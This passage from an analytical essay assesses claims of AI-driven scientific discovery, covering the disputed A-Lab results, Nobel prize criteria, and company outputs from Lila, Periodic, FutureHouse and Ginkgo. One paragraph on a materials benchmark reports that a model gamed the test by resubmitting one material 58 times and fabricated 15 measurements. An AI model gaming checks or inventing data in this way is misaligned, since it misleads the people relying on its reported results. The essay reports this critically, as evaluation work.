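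The most common problem concerned the order of atoms. When a crystal contains two similar metals, each may occupy its own positions, or the two may mix randomly over the same ones. Random mixing is hard to calculate, so the database behind the A-Lab's targets contained only ordered crystals. For about two thirds of the claimed successes, chemists already knew a disordered version of the same compound, and the lab had probably made that version instead. The two versions often give almost identical X-ray patterns.

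One target, for instance, contained magnesium, nickel and oxygen. An ordered arrangement of these atoms should produce extra peaks in the X-ray pattern, but the A-Lab's scan has none. The scan fits a random mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, which chemists have studied for years as a catalyst. Five other products, related to the pigment Naples Yellow, were very likely compounds that chemists had described in the 1980s.

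Leeman and colleagues also found that the expected pattern matched the measured one very poorly in 18 of the 36 results the lab classed as full successes. They accepted that the lab had made three compounds as predicted, a success rate of 5%, but other researchers had already published all three.

Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab team with Yan Zeng, replied to Palgrave's first criticisms in December 2023 with further data that he argued confirmed the compounds. He granted that a person could analyse the scans better, but wrote that the objective was "to show what an autonomous laboratory can achieve". That is a reasonable aim for an engineering project, but it doesn't justify calling the materials novel. Susan Latturner, a chemist at Florida State University, told Chemistry World that the approach deserved high-level publication, but that for the time being a knowledgeable person had to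 work out what the lab had made.

### What the correction changed

*Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals* (Dairaghi, 2026) reports that *Nature* published a formal correction in January 2026, more than two years after the paper. In the *Author Correction*, Szymanski and colleagues explain that they had meant the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They dropped one compound that was not new even to the platform, because it had been in the training data. They then re-analysed the scans by hand, confirmed 36 of the remaining 40 successes and judged the other four inconclusive. Reviewers checked this work.

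The paper's title now refers to "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials". The four main counts of the A-Lab's successes differ mostly because they count different things.

| Count | Successes | What counts as a success |
|---|---|---|
| Original paper, 2023 | 41 of 58 (71%) | Software finds that the target is most of the sample |
| Leeman and colleagues, generous count, 2024 | 3 of 58 (5%) | The lab made the predicted compound, even if others had published it |
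| Leeman and colleagues, strict count, 2024 | 0 of 58 | The compound is new to science |
| Correction, 2026 | 36 of 57 (63%) | The authors' check by hand confirms the target, ordered or partly disordered |

The corrected paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, reports 36 successes. It accepts a partly disordered version of a target as a success, and chemists often already knew the disordered version. Leeman and colleagues reject this standard because order affects magnetism and other properties. The 36 successes show that the lab can often make roughly what its designers ask for, but they do not establish that any of the compounds was new to science.

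Neither side remade the samples for its analysis. Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the measurements from published graphs, and the correction relies on the original scans. An outside laboratory could follow the recipes and measure which elements each compound contains, which an X-ray pattern alone may not reveal. Growing a single crystal would let the laboratory measure the structure much more accurately. It should also try to explain its measurements with known compounds, including leftover ingredients, and accept a new material only if it explains the data better.

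A search for earlier reports has to go beyond one database. The catalogue the A-Lab's team used has about 200,000 entries but lacks many known compounds. One of the lab's targets, a magnesium copper phosphate, matched a disordered compound that chemists had reported in 1990 but that was missing from the catalogue. Google DeepMind, which supplied some of the stability calculations, had used a 2021 copy of the catalogue, which could not have included anything published later.

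Suppose that 50 of 100 candidate materials are already known, and a search finds earlier reports of 80% of those 50. The other 10 known materials will be among the 60 that appear new, so 17% of the 60 are not new. If a second person searches independently and finds 80% of the known materials that the first search missed, only 2 of the remaining 52 are not new. The second search is especially worthwhile if the person doing it has an incentive to find earlier reports.

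Rediscovery still provides some evidence of a system's ability. Leeman and colleagues agree that DeepMind can count it as a success when other scientists make materials that its program GNoME had predicted without knowing of their work. GNoME predicted 2.2 million crystals. Two materials chemists, Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, reviewed a sample and found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful, as The Stack's *Scant evidence Google's AI chemistry claims were misleading* reports. Google stands by the work and points to predicted materials that outside scientists have since made, according to 404 Media's *Google says it discovered millions of new materials with AI*. Such cases are good evidence that those predictions were true, but a prediction is only part of a discovery if somebody else has to make the material and find out what it does.

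### What this means for Periodic Labs

Periodic's co-founder Ekin Dogus Cubuk was one of the A-Lab paper's 16 authors. He may have had no part in reading the scans, but his company plans to use the same basic method. Bort (2025), in *Top OpenAI, Google Brain researchers set off a $300M VC frenzy*, still credited A-Lab with "41 novel compounds" 19 months after Leeman and colleagues published their analysis.

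The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, one of Periodic's investors, makes a stronger claim for the method. Its article *Investing in Periodic Labs* argues that when you predict a material's properties and then make it, "you know definitively whether you were right". The A-Lab case is a good reason to doubt this, because a person or machine still has to interpret an experiment's measurements correctly.

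Mistakes matter more when a model learns from the results. Suppose a lab makes 1,000 samples, of which 100 contain the target. Its software correctly identifies 90 of those, but also wrongly reports the target in 90 of the other 900 (10%). The model then learns from 180 reported successes, half of which are false. *Dara* (Fei, McDermott and colleagues, 2025) warns that the algorithms that choose a lab's next experiments may handle such mistakes less well than human experts do.

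Fei, Ceder and colleagues developed Dara to reduce the problem. It searches for every combination of compounds that could plausibly explain a scan, and when several fit well, it ranks them and leaves the choice to a human expert or a further measurement. This should make the results more reliable, but a lab that needs an expert to settle ambiguous scans is less autonomous, and the lab should note this in its decision record. Researchers were still working on the problem in May 2026, when *Automated multiphase identification and refinement in powder diffraction using mismatch-tolerant machine learning* (2026) proposed a way to handle scans whose peaks do not line up with those in the database.

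Periodic has an advantage in its search for superconductors because it can directly measure the property it wants. If a sample loses all electrical resistance at a record temperature, that is important even if the software misidentifies the sample. This makes claims about a measured property easier to trust than claims to have made hundreds of new materials. The company would still have to find out which compound in the powder was responsible and rule out the sort of impurity that misled people about LK-99.

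### Who can win a Nobel Prize, and for what

Even 41 new oxides and phosphates would probably not have come close to a Nobel Prize. Bengt Nordén, a former chair of the Nobel Committee for Chemistry, told Scientific American that a discovery should be useful, have a rich impact, and lead to further scientific understanding. Amazon's rule that a material must work in the real world tests only the first of these criteria. A long list of stable compounds with no known use would have difficulty meeting any of them.

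Nordén's criteria are a good guide to what a judge should look for, but they do not specify how much usefulness or impact is enough. The Nobel Foundation's statutes do not specify this either. They require a work to have "outstanding importance", shown "by experience or expert scrutiny". In practice, the committees and the bodies that appoint them set the threshold.

The Nobel statutes allow up to three people to share a prize, for at most two separate works. The prize cannot go to someone who has already died, but a winner who dies after the announcement can still receive it. Nobody can apply on their own behalf. The work must be public, so a company that kept a discovery as a trade secret would be ineligible. Each prize-giving body may decide whether to honour institutions as well as people, but the science prizes have always gone to individuals.

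The statutes have no provision for giving a prize to software. The prize-giving bodies could add one, since a change needs only three of their five votes. Without such a provision, a prize for a machine's discovery would have to go to the people who built or ran the machine, or conceivably to their company. Anyone who takes Kitano's goal of winning a Nobel Prize literally should decide in advance whether an award to those people or their company would count.

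The official reason for an award also matters. Half of the 2024 chemistry prize went to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper for building the protein-prediction system AlphaFold, not for a discovery AlphaFold made on its own. If AlphaFold had chosen to study malaria, identified a protein the parasite depends on and worked out how to disable it, a prize for that finding would have rewarded a machine's discovery.

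### The wait for a prize

Alfred Nobel specified in his will that the prizes should reward work from "the preceding year", but the statutes allow older work if its significance has only recently become clear. Most prizes now go to such older work. *The Nobel Prize delay* (2014) measured how often the prize came more than 20 years after the discovery.

| Field | Prizes before 1940 that took over 20 years | Prizes after 1985 that took over 20 years |
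|---|---|---|
| Physics | 11% | 60% |
| Chemistry | 15% | 52% |
| Physiology or medicine | 24% | 49% |

In physics, 61% of the prizes before 1940 came within ten years of the discovery. Clancy reports in *Science is getting harder* that the wait has grown, with the share of awards going to papers less than 20 years old falling from about 90% before the 1970s to close to half by 2015.

If these delays continue, a discovery would have to be made by about 2030 to have an even chance of winning a prize by 2050, and somewhat earlier in physics. A machine that cured Alzheimer's disease in 2045 might not win by then, though it would have achieved the challenge's purpose.

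A machine can be much more likely to make a Nobel-level discovery by a given date than to have won a prize for it by then. Suppose a forecaster is 80% sure that a machine will make such a discovery in physics between 2031 and 2050, and thinks each year equally likely. About 40% of recent physics prizes came within 20 years of the discovery. If a discovery's chance of having won rises steadily to 40% over its first 20 years, one made at a random point in the period has about a 20% chance of a prize by the end of 2050. The forecaster should then put the probability of a prize by that date at 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%.

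This calculation is rough and somewhat generous, because it assumes that every deserving discovery eventually wins. Some prizes come quickly. AlphaFold's developers won three years after publishing their method in full, and the physicists who first detected gravitational waves, in 2015, won in 2017. But Einstein had predicted those waves a century earlier, and *Two Types of Natural Kind Discovery* (2025) finds that discoveries scientists observed before they understood them waited more than twice as long for the prize as those that theory had predicted. Kitano's plan to search widely for unexpected results would tend to produce the kind that waits longer.

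### Comparing a result with past winners

A better test is to ask experts whether the machine's result is as important as discoveries that have already won a Nobel Prize. Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, and the physicist Michael Nielsen used a similar method for a 2018 article in *The Atlantic* on whether scientific discoveries had become less important over time. They showed scientists pairs of prize-winning discoveries from their own field and asked which was more important. UnHerd quotes them calling the survey "a round-robin tournament". Clancy gives the example of a physicist choosing between giant magnetoresistance, which won in 2007, and the Compton effect, which won in 1927.

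People find it easier to choose between two discoveries than to rate one out of ten, because they don't have to agree on what a seven means. Comparing discoveries this way also requires no definition of importance, and it uses the Nobel committees' past decisions as the standard, so judges don't have to wait for the next one.

To adapt it, the organisers of a test would recruit scientists with no stake in the machine and choose past prize-winning discoveries at random from the same field as the machine's result. Each judge would read short descriptions of the result and one past discovery, written in the same neutral style and without saying who or what made either. The judges would recognise many of the old discoveries, so the comparison could never be fully blind. It would also favour discoveries whose consequences people have had time to see, such as the neutron, which led to nuclear power.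 Waiting about five years before judging would reduce the machine's disadvantage and leave time to check that its result is true, which took more than two years for the A-Lab.

The organisers also have to decide what score is good enough. If judges ranked discoveries perfectly, a result in the middle of past winners would win half of its comparisons with them, and one better than only a quarter of them would win 25%. A threshold of 50% would exclude half of the past winners, so 25% is arguably fairer. The judges should also compare past winners with some well-regarded discoveries that never won a prize. If those score 45%, a score of 45% is poor evidence of Nobel weight.

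Suppose 20 judges each make one comparison, and 9 of them (45%) prefer the machine's result. The standard error, which measures how much this percentage would typically vary between panels, is √(0.45 × 0.55 / 20), or about 11 percentage points. Plausible true values lie within about two standard errors of 45%, from roughly 23% to 67%. So the result might be more important than two thirds of past winners, or it might fall below even the 25% threshold.

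If judges in general would prefer a result only 30% of the time, a panel of 20 would still give it nine or more votes about 11% of the time. Narrowing the range of uncertainty around nine votes out of 20 (45%) to 5 points either side would take about 380 independent comparisons.

Asking the same 20 judges to make more comparisons improves precision less than the number of answers suggests, because each judge's answers may be related. A judge who dislikes theoretical work, for example, may vote against a theoretical result every time. If each judge makes 10 comparisons and the answers from one judge have a correlation of 0.2, the 200 answers give only as much information as about 71 independent ones, and the standard error is about 6 points instead of 3.5. Recruiting more judges is better, though a small field may not have hundreds of qualified people with no connection to the project.

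Collison and Nielsen's survey also stopped at the 1980s. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Science is getting less bang for its buck* (2018), they explain that only three discoveries made since 1990 had won a Nobel Prize by then, too few to judge the decade. A test of a machine's result would similarly compare it mainly with work that was decades old. That drawback is worth accepting for a standard that nobody can adjust after seeing the result.

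### Citations and surprise

Citations are much easier to collect than expert opinions, and they provide some evidence of Nobel weight. *Why it has become more difficult to predict Nobel Prize winners* (2008) found that between 1901 and 1945, physics and chemistry laureates reached their highest citation rankings at about the time they won. Citations were less useful for predicting the medicine prize, and as the title suggests, prediction has become harder since then.

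A high citation count should not be enough to pass a result as being of Nobel weight, partly because so many papers are highly cited. The three science prizes can reward at most six works a year, or 150 in 25 years. Even if each work corresponded to one paper and all 150 papers were among the 10,000 most cited of the period, a paper chosen at random from that list would have only a 1.5% chance of being one of them. Many heavily cited papers describe useful methods or review other people's work. AI systems that write papers could also inflate citation counts by citing each other. A low count ten years after a supposedly revolutionary result would still be a warning sign.

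The other option is to measure how much a result surprises experts. They have to be asked before they hear about it, because people tend to think afterwards that they knew it all along. The organisers could describe 50 possible findings, including the machine's, and ask experts to give each a probability. If they gave the machine's finding 2% and other laboratories then confirmed it, the machine had probably found something that people in the field would not have looked for.

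Surprise is a poor measure of importance. A false result can be more surprising than any true one, and many surprising truths have few consequences. Some very important discoveries hardly surprise anyone. Most physicists, for example, expected gravitational waves to exist long before the first detection. Surprise is more useful as a check on novelty, since a specialist who is not surprised may be able to name the paper that reported the same thing first.

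## What the company laboratories have produced so far

By December 2026 the companies had released a handful of results that outsiders can examine, none of them a Nobel-level discovery. The most substantial concern medicines and protein production, where a test in cells or a test tube takes hours or days. New materials, which Lila and Periodic both promise, have been slower to appear. The same questions apply to every result: what the team tested, what they compared it with, who chose the problem, who ran the experiments, where the team published, and whether anyone else has repeated the work.

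### Lila's catalysts and antibodies

Lila claimed four early achievements: mRNA that outperformed commercial medicines, hundreds of antibodies and other molecules that bind to disease targets, cheap catalysts for making hydrogen, and a material that captured carbon better than leading products. By December 2025 it had released no data on any of them, according to Contrary Research.

The catalysts are the closest Lila has come to its aim of replacing iridium. Von Maltzahn said in April 2025 that two scientists had used the company's system to find electrodes made of common metals that performed about as well as platinum and cost a thousandth as much. We learn little from the saving, because almost any catalyst made from common metals would be that much cheaper. A kilogram of nickel costs well under a thousandth as much as a kilogram of platinum.

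The comparison with platinum also leaves out the oxygen reaction, which is the harder half of splitting water. An electrolyser has two electrodes, one that releases hydrogen and one that releases oxygen. In compact electrolysers with an acidic membrane, platinum catalyses the hydrogen reaction and iridium the oxygen reaction, and most common metals dissolve in the acid. Older alkaline electrolysers have used nickel for decades. To judge Lila's catalyst, a chemist would need to know which reaction it drives, whether it works in acid or alkali, at what current, and how many hours it lasts.

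The claim about antibodies also lacks a number, because Lila doesn't say how many attempts it made. At Chai Discovery, a rival that designs antibodies with AI, one in five designs binds to the intended target. At that rate, 300 successful molecules would take 1,500 attempts. Lila's "hundreds" could have come from 1,500 attempts or 150,000, and only the smaller figure would suggest that its AI is good at choosing what to test.

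Users still set the objective and interpret the results, and as of December 2025 scientists had to supervise the machines.

### An mRNA therapy tested in primates

Lila has released more about its work on mRNA, the molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. Cells destroy mRNA within minutes or hours, which limits how much protein a dose can produce. Lila Sciences' *From prompt to CAR-T* (2026), published in August, reports that the company has designed, made and tested in living cells more than 950,000 mRNA sequences, about 17 times its total a year earlier. Lila's model adjusts three parts of the molecule together: the opening section, which affects how readily a cell starts reading it; the coding section; and the end section, which affects how long the molecule lasts.

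One of Lila's mRNA designs carries instructions for erythropoietin, or EPO, a protein that makes the body produce red blood cells. On day 15 it was producing as much EPO as a benchmark mRNA had on day 2. If both had started at the same level and declined at steady rates, Lila's version would have lasted 7.5 times as long. Lila's designs for five other proteins also lasted longer than the benchmarks. Lila could compare its designs only with published sequences, because drug companies keep their best formulations secret. Patients with anaemia can already get long-acting forms of the EPO protein, injected only every few weeks, so the result is stronger evidence of Lila's ability to design mRNA than of a better treatment for anaemia.

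The more ambitious claim concerns CAR-T therapy, which alters a patient's immune cells so they attack chosen targets, usually the B cells involved in some blood cancers and autoimmune diseases. Doctors normally remove the immune cells, alter them in a laboratory and return them. A newer approach alters the cells inside the body, using mRNA carried in tiny fat particles. Over the 4 July weekend in 2025, von Maltzahn asked whether Lila's long-lasting mRNA could improve this approach. Three Lila scientists, none of them a CAR-T specialist, had designs ready within two weeks. They tested the designs in cells, then in mice, then in non-human primates, in under six months and, by Lila's estimate, at a tenth of the usual cost. They presented the results in 2026 at a gene-therapy conference in Boston.

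In the primates, Lila's version reduced B cells in the blood almost to zero by day 4. Lila writes that it kept them there through day 14, but according to its chart caption, they were at 45% of their starting level by then, so the near-total depletion evidently lasted only until about day 7. The benchmark, which Lila does not identify, did considerably worse, with B cells at 146% of their starting level on day 14.

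Lila also has not published the number of animals, which greatly affects how easily chance could produce such a result. If the two therapies were equally good and each group had two animals, there would be a one in six chance that both animals given Lila's version ended up with fewer B cells than both of the others. With three animals in each group, the chance of such a complete separation would be one in 20, and with four it would be one in 70. An average can also conceal failures. Two animals at 10% and one at 115% average 45%, even though the treatment failed in the third.

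Much of the design resembled a therapy that Hunter and colleagues had described in *Science* in June 2025, a few weeks before von Maltzahn's question. That therapy used fat particles to deliver mRNA to immune cells carrying a marker called CD8, and the mRNA directed those cells against B cells, according to a summary from France's Institut national du cancer. It worked in rodents and monkeys. Lila's team also aimed its particles at CD8 but targeted a different protein on the B cells. Its main contribution appears to be longer-lasting mRNA.

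Longer B cell depletion isn't always better. Hunter and colleagues found that after monkeys had a deep but temporary loss of B cells, those that grew back were mostly new cells that had not yet responded to anything, which suggested that the immune system had reset. That may be enough to treat an autoimmune disease, and longer depletion gives the patient more time to catch an infection. In blood cancer, longer depletion could well be an advantage.

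This is still impressive work if the animal data hold up, and it is the best evidence so far that a general platform can help people work outside their own speciality. However, a decision record would show that a person chose the problem, and Lila does not say whether the scientists or the AI chose the two targets. The estimate of a tenth of the cost probably leaves out most of what Lila spent on the platform. If the platform cost $200 million to build and eventually served 20 such projects, each project's share would be $10 million, on top of three scientists' salaries.

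### What Periodic has shown

By December 2026 Periodic had not made public a superconductor that works at a higher temperature than existing ones, or data that outsiders could check on any other new material. Its most important release so far is Periodic Neon, an AI model released in mid-September. Periodic built it from Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model that anyone can download and modify, according to DeepTech深科技's *OpenAI前高管用Kimi训出万亿参数模型，部分能力超GPT-6，已接入材料实验室* (2026). It has about a trillion parameters, and Periodic trained it further on data from its own laboratory to interpret X-ray diffraction patterns, 机器之心 reports. It outscored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark that Periodic designed. 网易's *1300张卡叫板10万卡！前OpenAI副总裁出手，硬核难题击败GPT-6 Astra* (2026) emphasizes the difference in resources, comparing Periodic's 1,300 chips with 100,000.

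Reading X-ray patterns is a sensible place to start for a company that promised an AI scientist, because misread patterns undermined the A-Lab's claims. The skill matters even more to Periodic because it wants to train its models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when it succeeds. Experiments are supposed to decide the reward, and Contrary Research quotes the company's founders as saying that "nature is our RL environment". With a powder sample, however, the reward depends on how Neon reads an X-ray pattern, so its mistakes would become part of the training.

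Neon had an advantage on the benchmark if the test patterns came from the same instruments as its training data. The score also depends on the mix of samples. If 90% of the patterns came from simple, well-ordered crystals, a model could score 90% while misidentifying every disordered one, and disordered crystals caused most of the problems at the A-Lab. A more convincing test would use patterns from other laboratories, taken from samples mixed from pure compounds so that their contents are known for certain.

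Periodic also reportedly had paying customers in the semiconductor industry by March 2026, but it has not named them or described anything they achieved with its help. In June, Contrary Research attributed the higher valuation then under discussion to this early business "rather than a demonstrated scientific breakthrough".

The founders describe the search for a superconductor as a set of smaller goals, such as automating synthesis, measurement and simulation, each useful in itself. Neon is progress on measurement. But the companies' critics will not give full credit for meeting only the smaller goals, and the main goal remains far off. After decades of effort by the whole field, the best superconductor at ordinary pressure that the founders cite works at about 135 kelvin, or −138°C.

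Finding a new superconductor would not by itself meet the aim in Periodic's launch statement, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI Scientists in the Lab* (2025). A university-led team found two new superconductors in 2026 by using machine learning to narrow an almost unlimited range of combinations to a list of promising candidates, according to Aalto University's *Researchers identify new superconductors unlocking process that could yield thousands more*.

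Radical AI, Periodic's closest competitor, has robotic materials laboratories in Brooklyn and a US Air Force contract to look for alloys for hypersonic flight. The contract shows that a customer is interested, but not yet that the method works.

### Robin and Kosmos

FutureHouse described its system Robin in a May 2025 preprint. Robin combines AI agents that search the scientific literature with one that analyses data. The team asked it to find a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness in which cells at the back of the eye deteriorate. Robin proposed helping one layer of these cells to clear away debris, suggested drugs that might do so, and recommended a test. People ran the tests on cells in the laboratory and gave Robin the results.

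The first round pointed to a compound that blocks an enzyme called ROCK. Robin then proposed an experiment to find out which genes the compound affected, and analysed the data, which showed increased activity in a gene for a pump that removes fats from cells. This might explain the compound's effect. In the next round Robin suggested ripasudil, another ROCK blocker, which people in Japan have used to treat glaucoma since 2014. Ripasudil made the cells clear debris more effectively.

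This was a closed loop, although people did the bench work that robots did for Adam. Robin formed the hypotheses, chose what to test next and interpreted the results, so its decision record would resemble Adam's. FutureHouse said that nobody had proposed ripasudil for this disease before. That is a fairly narrow form of novelty, since eye researchers were already studying ROCK blockers for other conditions. The experiment compared ripasudil's effect on cells with no treatment and with other candidate drugs, which is appropriate for a first experiment but far from showing that the drug helps patients. Ripasudil comes as an eye drop for a disease at the front of the eye, so researchers would still have to get enough of it to the retina at the back and then run a clinical trial.

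Kosmos, which FutureHouse and Edison released in November 2025, attempts more of the thinking but does no physical work. A scientist gives it a dataset and a broad objective, and it spends up to 12 hours analysing the data, reading papers and forming hypotheses. Its many agents record their findings in a shared model of the problem. On average, a run reads about 1,500 papers and writes 42,000 lines of code. Scientists who worked with the team estimated that one long run did about six months of their work.

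Kosmos is unusual among these systems because its makers measured how often it was wrong. Independent scientists checked 102 statements from its reports and judged 79.4% of them accurate, though the errors were not evenly spread.

| Kind of statement in Kosmos's reports | Share judged accurate |
|---|---|
| Results of analysing data | 85.5% |
| Claims about the published literature | 82.1% |
| Interpretations that combine several findings | 57.9% |

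A discovery would normally appear in the interpretations, and only slightly more than half of those were right. This figure comes from only 19 statements, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 to 80%. If a conclusion depends on two data analyses and one interpretation, and each is right at the average rate for its type, all three will be right only 42% of the time. Scientists might still find Kosmos well worth using, because checking a promising idea can be much quicker than thinking of it, but the estimate of six months saved does not account for the time spent finding the mistakes.

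The team reported seven findings from Kosmos. Three matched results that human researchers had already reached but Kosmos had not seen, such as the finding that humidity during one stage of manufacture strongly affects how well a kind of solar cell performs. These rediscoveries are good evidence that the method can work because people had reached the same answers independently. The team presented the other four findings as new. One links ageing to lower activity of certain genes in brain cells that Alzheimer's disease attacks early. Kosmos found this link in existing data, and it would take new experiments to show that the lower activity causes damage.

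### A closed loop with GPT-5 at Ginkgo

The clearest example of a language model directing robots on a large scale came from OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, not from Lila or Periodic. In February 2026, the two companies reported that they had connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's automated laboratory in Boston. They aimed to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of molecules extracted from cells rather than in living cells.

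GPT-5 proposed recipes for the mixture, software checked that the robots could carry them out, and the robots ran them and returned the measurements. The model used the results to design the next batch. In six rounds the laboratory tested more than 36,000 recipes. The best recipe produced a fluorescent protein for about $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 for the best earlier method.

This result scores well on most of the questions. It has a published comparison and a number that outsiders can check. Ginkgo sells the improved mixture, so another laboratory can buy some and measure the yield. People chose the problem, the protein and the measure of success, and they helped with protocols and supplies. The main limitation is that the team optimised the mixture for a single protein, which biologists often choose because its glow makes it easy to measure. The mixture might save much less when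 used to make an antibody.

It's also hard to separate the model's contribution from the robots'. With 36,000 tests, even a simple search might have found a better recipe. To measure the model's contribution, researchers could have an ordinary optimisation program, or random choice, select the same number of tests in the same laboratory, as the builders of Adam did in 2004. If the ordinary program had saved 35%, GPT-5's choices would account for only the last five percentage points.

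The 36,000 tests averaged 6,000 per round over six rounds, a number few human teams could design, run and analyse by hand. This supports the companies' argument that parallel testing can make up for slow experiments. Cell-free synthesis suits parallel testing especially well because each reaction takes hours, fits into a tiny well and gives a single number.

### Materials that models cannot say how to make

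In materials science, the difficulty often lies in making a material after AI has predicted it. AI has identified millions of crystal structures that calculations suggest are stable, but laboratories had made only several hundred of them, according to *From prediction to realization*, a 2026 review of AI for materials discovery.

Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench* measures this gap in language models. It tested seven models on finding new materials for computer chips with stacked layers of memory and logic. Such chips could use far less energy moving data, but they overheat because the insulating material between the layers conducts heat poorly. The models had to find stable, reasonably strong insulators that conduct heat well, then write a recipe for making each one as a thin film. The benchmark's software recalculated the materials' properties, and another language model graded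 the recipes using criteria written by thin-film specialists.

The models found more than 500 materials that were new according to the benchmark's checks and met the targets in calculations. Only one had a plausible recipe. The graders' verdicts on four of the models show that the others were far from plausible.

| Model | Recipes graded | Too flawed to attempt | Possible but unlikely to work | Plausible |
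|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80 | 81% | 18% | 1 recipe |
| Claude Fable 5 | 160 | 88% | 12% | None |
| Claude Opus 5 | 222 | 96% | 4% | None |
| Kimi K3 | 43 | 100% | None | None |

One plausible recipe is too few to show that GPT-5.6 Sol is better at writing recipes than the other three models. It wrote about 16% of the recipes in the table, so if all four models were equally good, there would be about a one-in-six chance that the only plausible recipe was one of its own. Its smaller share of badly flawed recipes is better evidence.

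Some of the models also exploited weaknesses in the test. In one run Claude Fable 5 submitted the same material 58 times, each time describing it with a larger repeating block of atoms so that the software would count it as new. In another it made up 15 thermal conductivity measurements in a row. Outsiders should count a company's discoveries, because a company whose system resubmitted materials this way might announce 58 when it had made one or none.

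Discovered Materials is trying to make the one material with a plausible recipe. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so the success rate is probably now higher than one in 500. Thin films are also harder to make than the baked powders Periodic started with. The benchmark is therefore a poor guide to how often Periodic's experiments succeed, but it supports the company's view that calculation alone is not enough. It also suggests why Periodic's customers in the chip industry, which depends on thin films, may have to wait for help with the hardest part.

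### The results beside the promises

The table below puts the main results through the same questions.

| Result | Compared with | Who chose the problem | Who ran the experiments | Where published | Repeated by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lila's catalysts | Platinum | People | Lila's laboratory, under supervision | Interviews and announcements, without data | None reported |
| Lila's CAR-T therapy | An unnamed benchmark | Lila's chief executive | Three scientists using Lila's platform | Company website and a conference | None reported |
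| Periodic Neon | GPT-6 Astra | People | Periodic's laboratory supplied the data | Company announcement | None reported |
| Robin's use of ripasudil | Untreated cells and other drugs | People | People | Preprint | None reported |
| Kosmos's seven findings | Checks by scientists | People | Nobody; it used existing data | Preprint | Three matched independent human work |
| GPT-5 at Ginkgo | Best earlier published cost | People | Robots, with some human help | Preprint | None reported, but the mixture is on sale |
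| Material Discovery Bench | Specialists' criteria for recipes | People | Computers, with one laboratory attempt under way | Company website | None reported |

In every case people chose the problem. The systems now do much of the work at Level 4 on Fox and Martens's scale, where a machine runs a closed loop toward goals set by people. Robin and Kosmos also form hypotheses and interpret results within a subject they are given. None of these examples tests whether a machine can recognise which questions are worth a year of work.

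Measured against what the companies promised, the record is mixed, and for several promises the date is still years away.

| Promise | What exists by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse: semi-autonomous AIs for research, by about 2033 | Robin and Kosmos | Met, if "semi-autonomous" allows people to choose the question and do the bench work |
| Sam Rodriques of FutureHouse: a Nobel-worthy discovery by AI by about 2030 | Nothing of that importance from these laboratories | Not yet due |
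| Lila: AI that conducts every step of the scientific method | A platform that designs and tests, with people setting goals and supervising | Partly met |
| Lila: scientific superintelligence | No contest against named human experts | Impossible to judge |
| Lila: a replacement for iridium | Electrodes made of common metals, with no public data on how long they last | Impossible to judge |
| Periodic: AI scientists that run their own laboratory | A model that reads X-ray patterns, but no public record of a whole project | Partly met |
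| Periodic: a better superconductor | None public | Not yet due, because Periodic set no date |
| Dario Amodei: decades of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years | A disputed starting point | Impossible to judge |
| US Genesis Mission: double research productivity by about 2035 | No agreed measure | Not yet due |
| Discovery Loop: automated research | No result yet that outsiders could compare | Impossible to judge |
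| Warp Sciences: an automated laboratory for drug chemistry | A company launched in October 2026 | Not yet due |
| Amazon Discovery Labs: materials that work in real use | Nine projects announced on 1 December 2026 | Not yet due |
| AWS: access for other companies in the second half of 2027 | Not available yet | Not yet due |

The one promise that somebody has arguably met in full was also the most modest.

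### Young and secretive, or slower than promised?

One explanation for such a thin record is that the companies have barely started. Periodic is less than two years old, and Lila's newest laboratory, a 270,000-square-foot building outside Boston, is supposed to run experiments around the clock in a single closed loop, which implies that its existing laboratories do not yet work that way. Good results can also take a long time to become public. A company that finds a valuable catalyst has reason to keep the recipe secret, and its customers may insist on it. Gerbrand Ceder of the A-Lab expects a great deal from such laboratories. "I don't think people know what's about to hit them," he said in Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*

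The less flattering explanation is that the laboratory work is harder than the companies suggested. Recursion Pharmaceuticals, founded in 2013, has automated laboratories that can run millions of experiments a week, but neither it nor its rivals had an approved AI-discovered drug by September 2025. Running that many experiments was evidently not enough by itself to produce one. Recursion's market value fell from $2.2 billion in December 2025 to $1.7 billion in June 2026. Contrary Research warns that an autonomous laboratory is expensive to run, so several years without a clear result would make it harder for Periodic to raise money even if its approach is sound.

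A young company's failure to publish a major discovery so far is only weak evidence that its laboratory is slower than promised. Suppose an outsider starts out thinking the two explanations equally likely. The chance that at least one of the companies would have published a major, confirmed discovery by now might be 40% if the laboratories work as well as promised, and 10% if they are slower. Seeing no such discovery should then lower the outsider's confidence in the optimistic explanation from 50% to 40%. If there is still none by 2030, and the chances of one by then were 90% and 40%, that confidence should fall to about 14%.

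The results so far fit a combination of the two. The loops have produced improvements within months where a test is quick, cheap and easy to measure, as with mRNA in cells or a glowing protein, but little where somebody has to work out how to make a solid material and then prove what it is. Secrecy does not easily explain why Lila has published so little about its catalysts. A durability test begun when Lila announced them in March 2025 would have run for more than 15,000 hours by now, and Lila could publish that figure without revealing the recipe.

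Patent applications will reveal some of what the companies have kept secret, because most patent offices publish them 18 months after filing. An application Lila filed in March 2025 would normally have become public in September 2026, and one for a therapy it finished testing at the start of 2026 should appear by the middle of 2027.

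## What the mathematical proofs of 2026 show about the ambition

The strongest discoveries that machines have made so far needed no laboratory. Between May and November 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic solved mathematical problems that people had worked on for decades, and in one case since 1859. In two of these cases, people and AI divided the work very differently. In one, a mathematician guided an AI model towards a single proof, while in the other a company gave a model thousands of problems and mostly left it alone.

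### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer in a fairly regular way as you count higher. A standard formula estimates about 78,628 primes below a million. There are 78,498, so the estimate is off by 130. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, this error never grows much faster than the square root of the number you count up to, which for a million is 1,000. Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis as a claim about where the zeta function equals zero. Hundreds of papers and books explore what would follow from it, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026).

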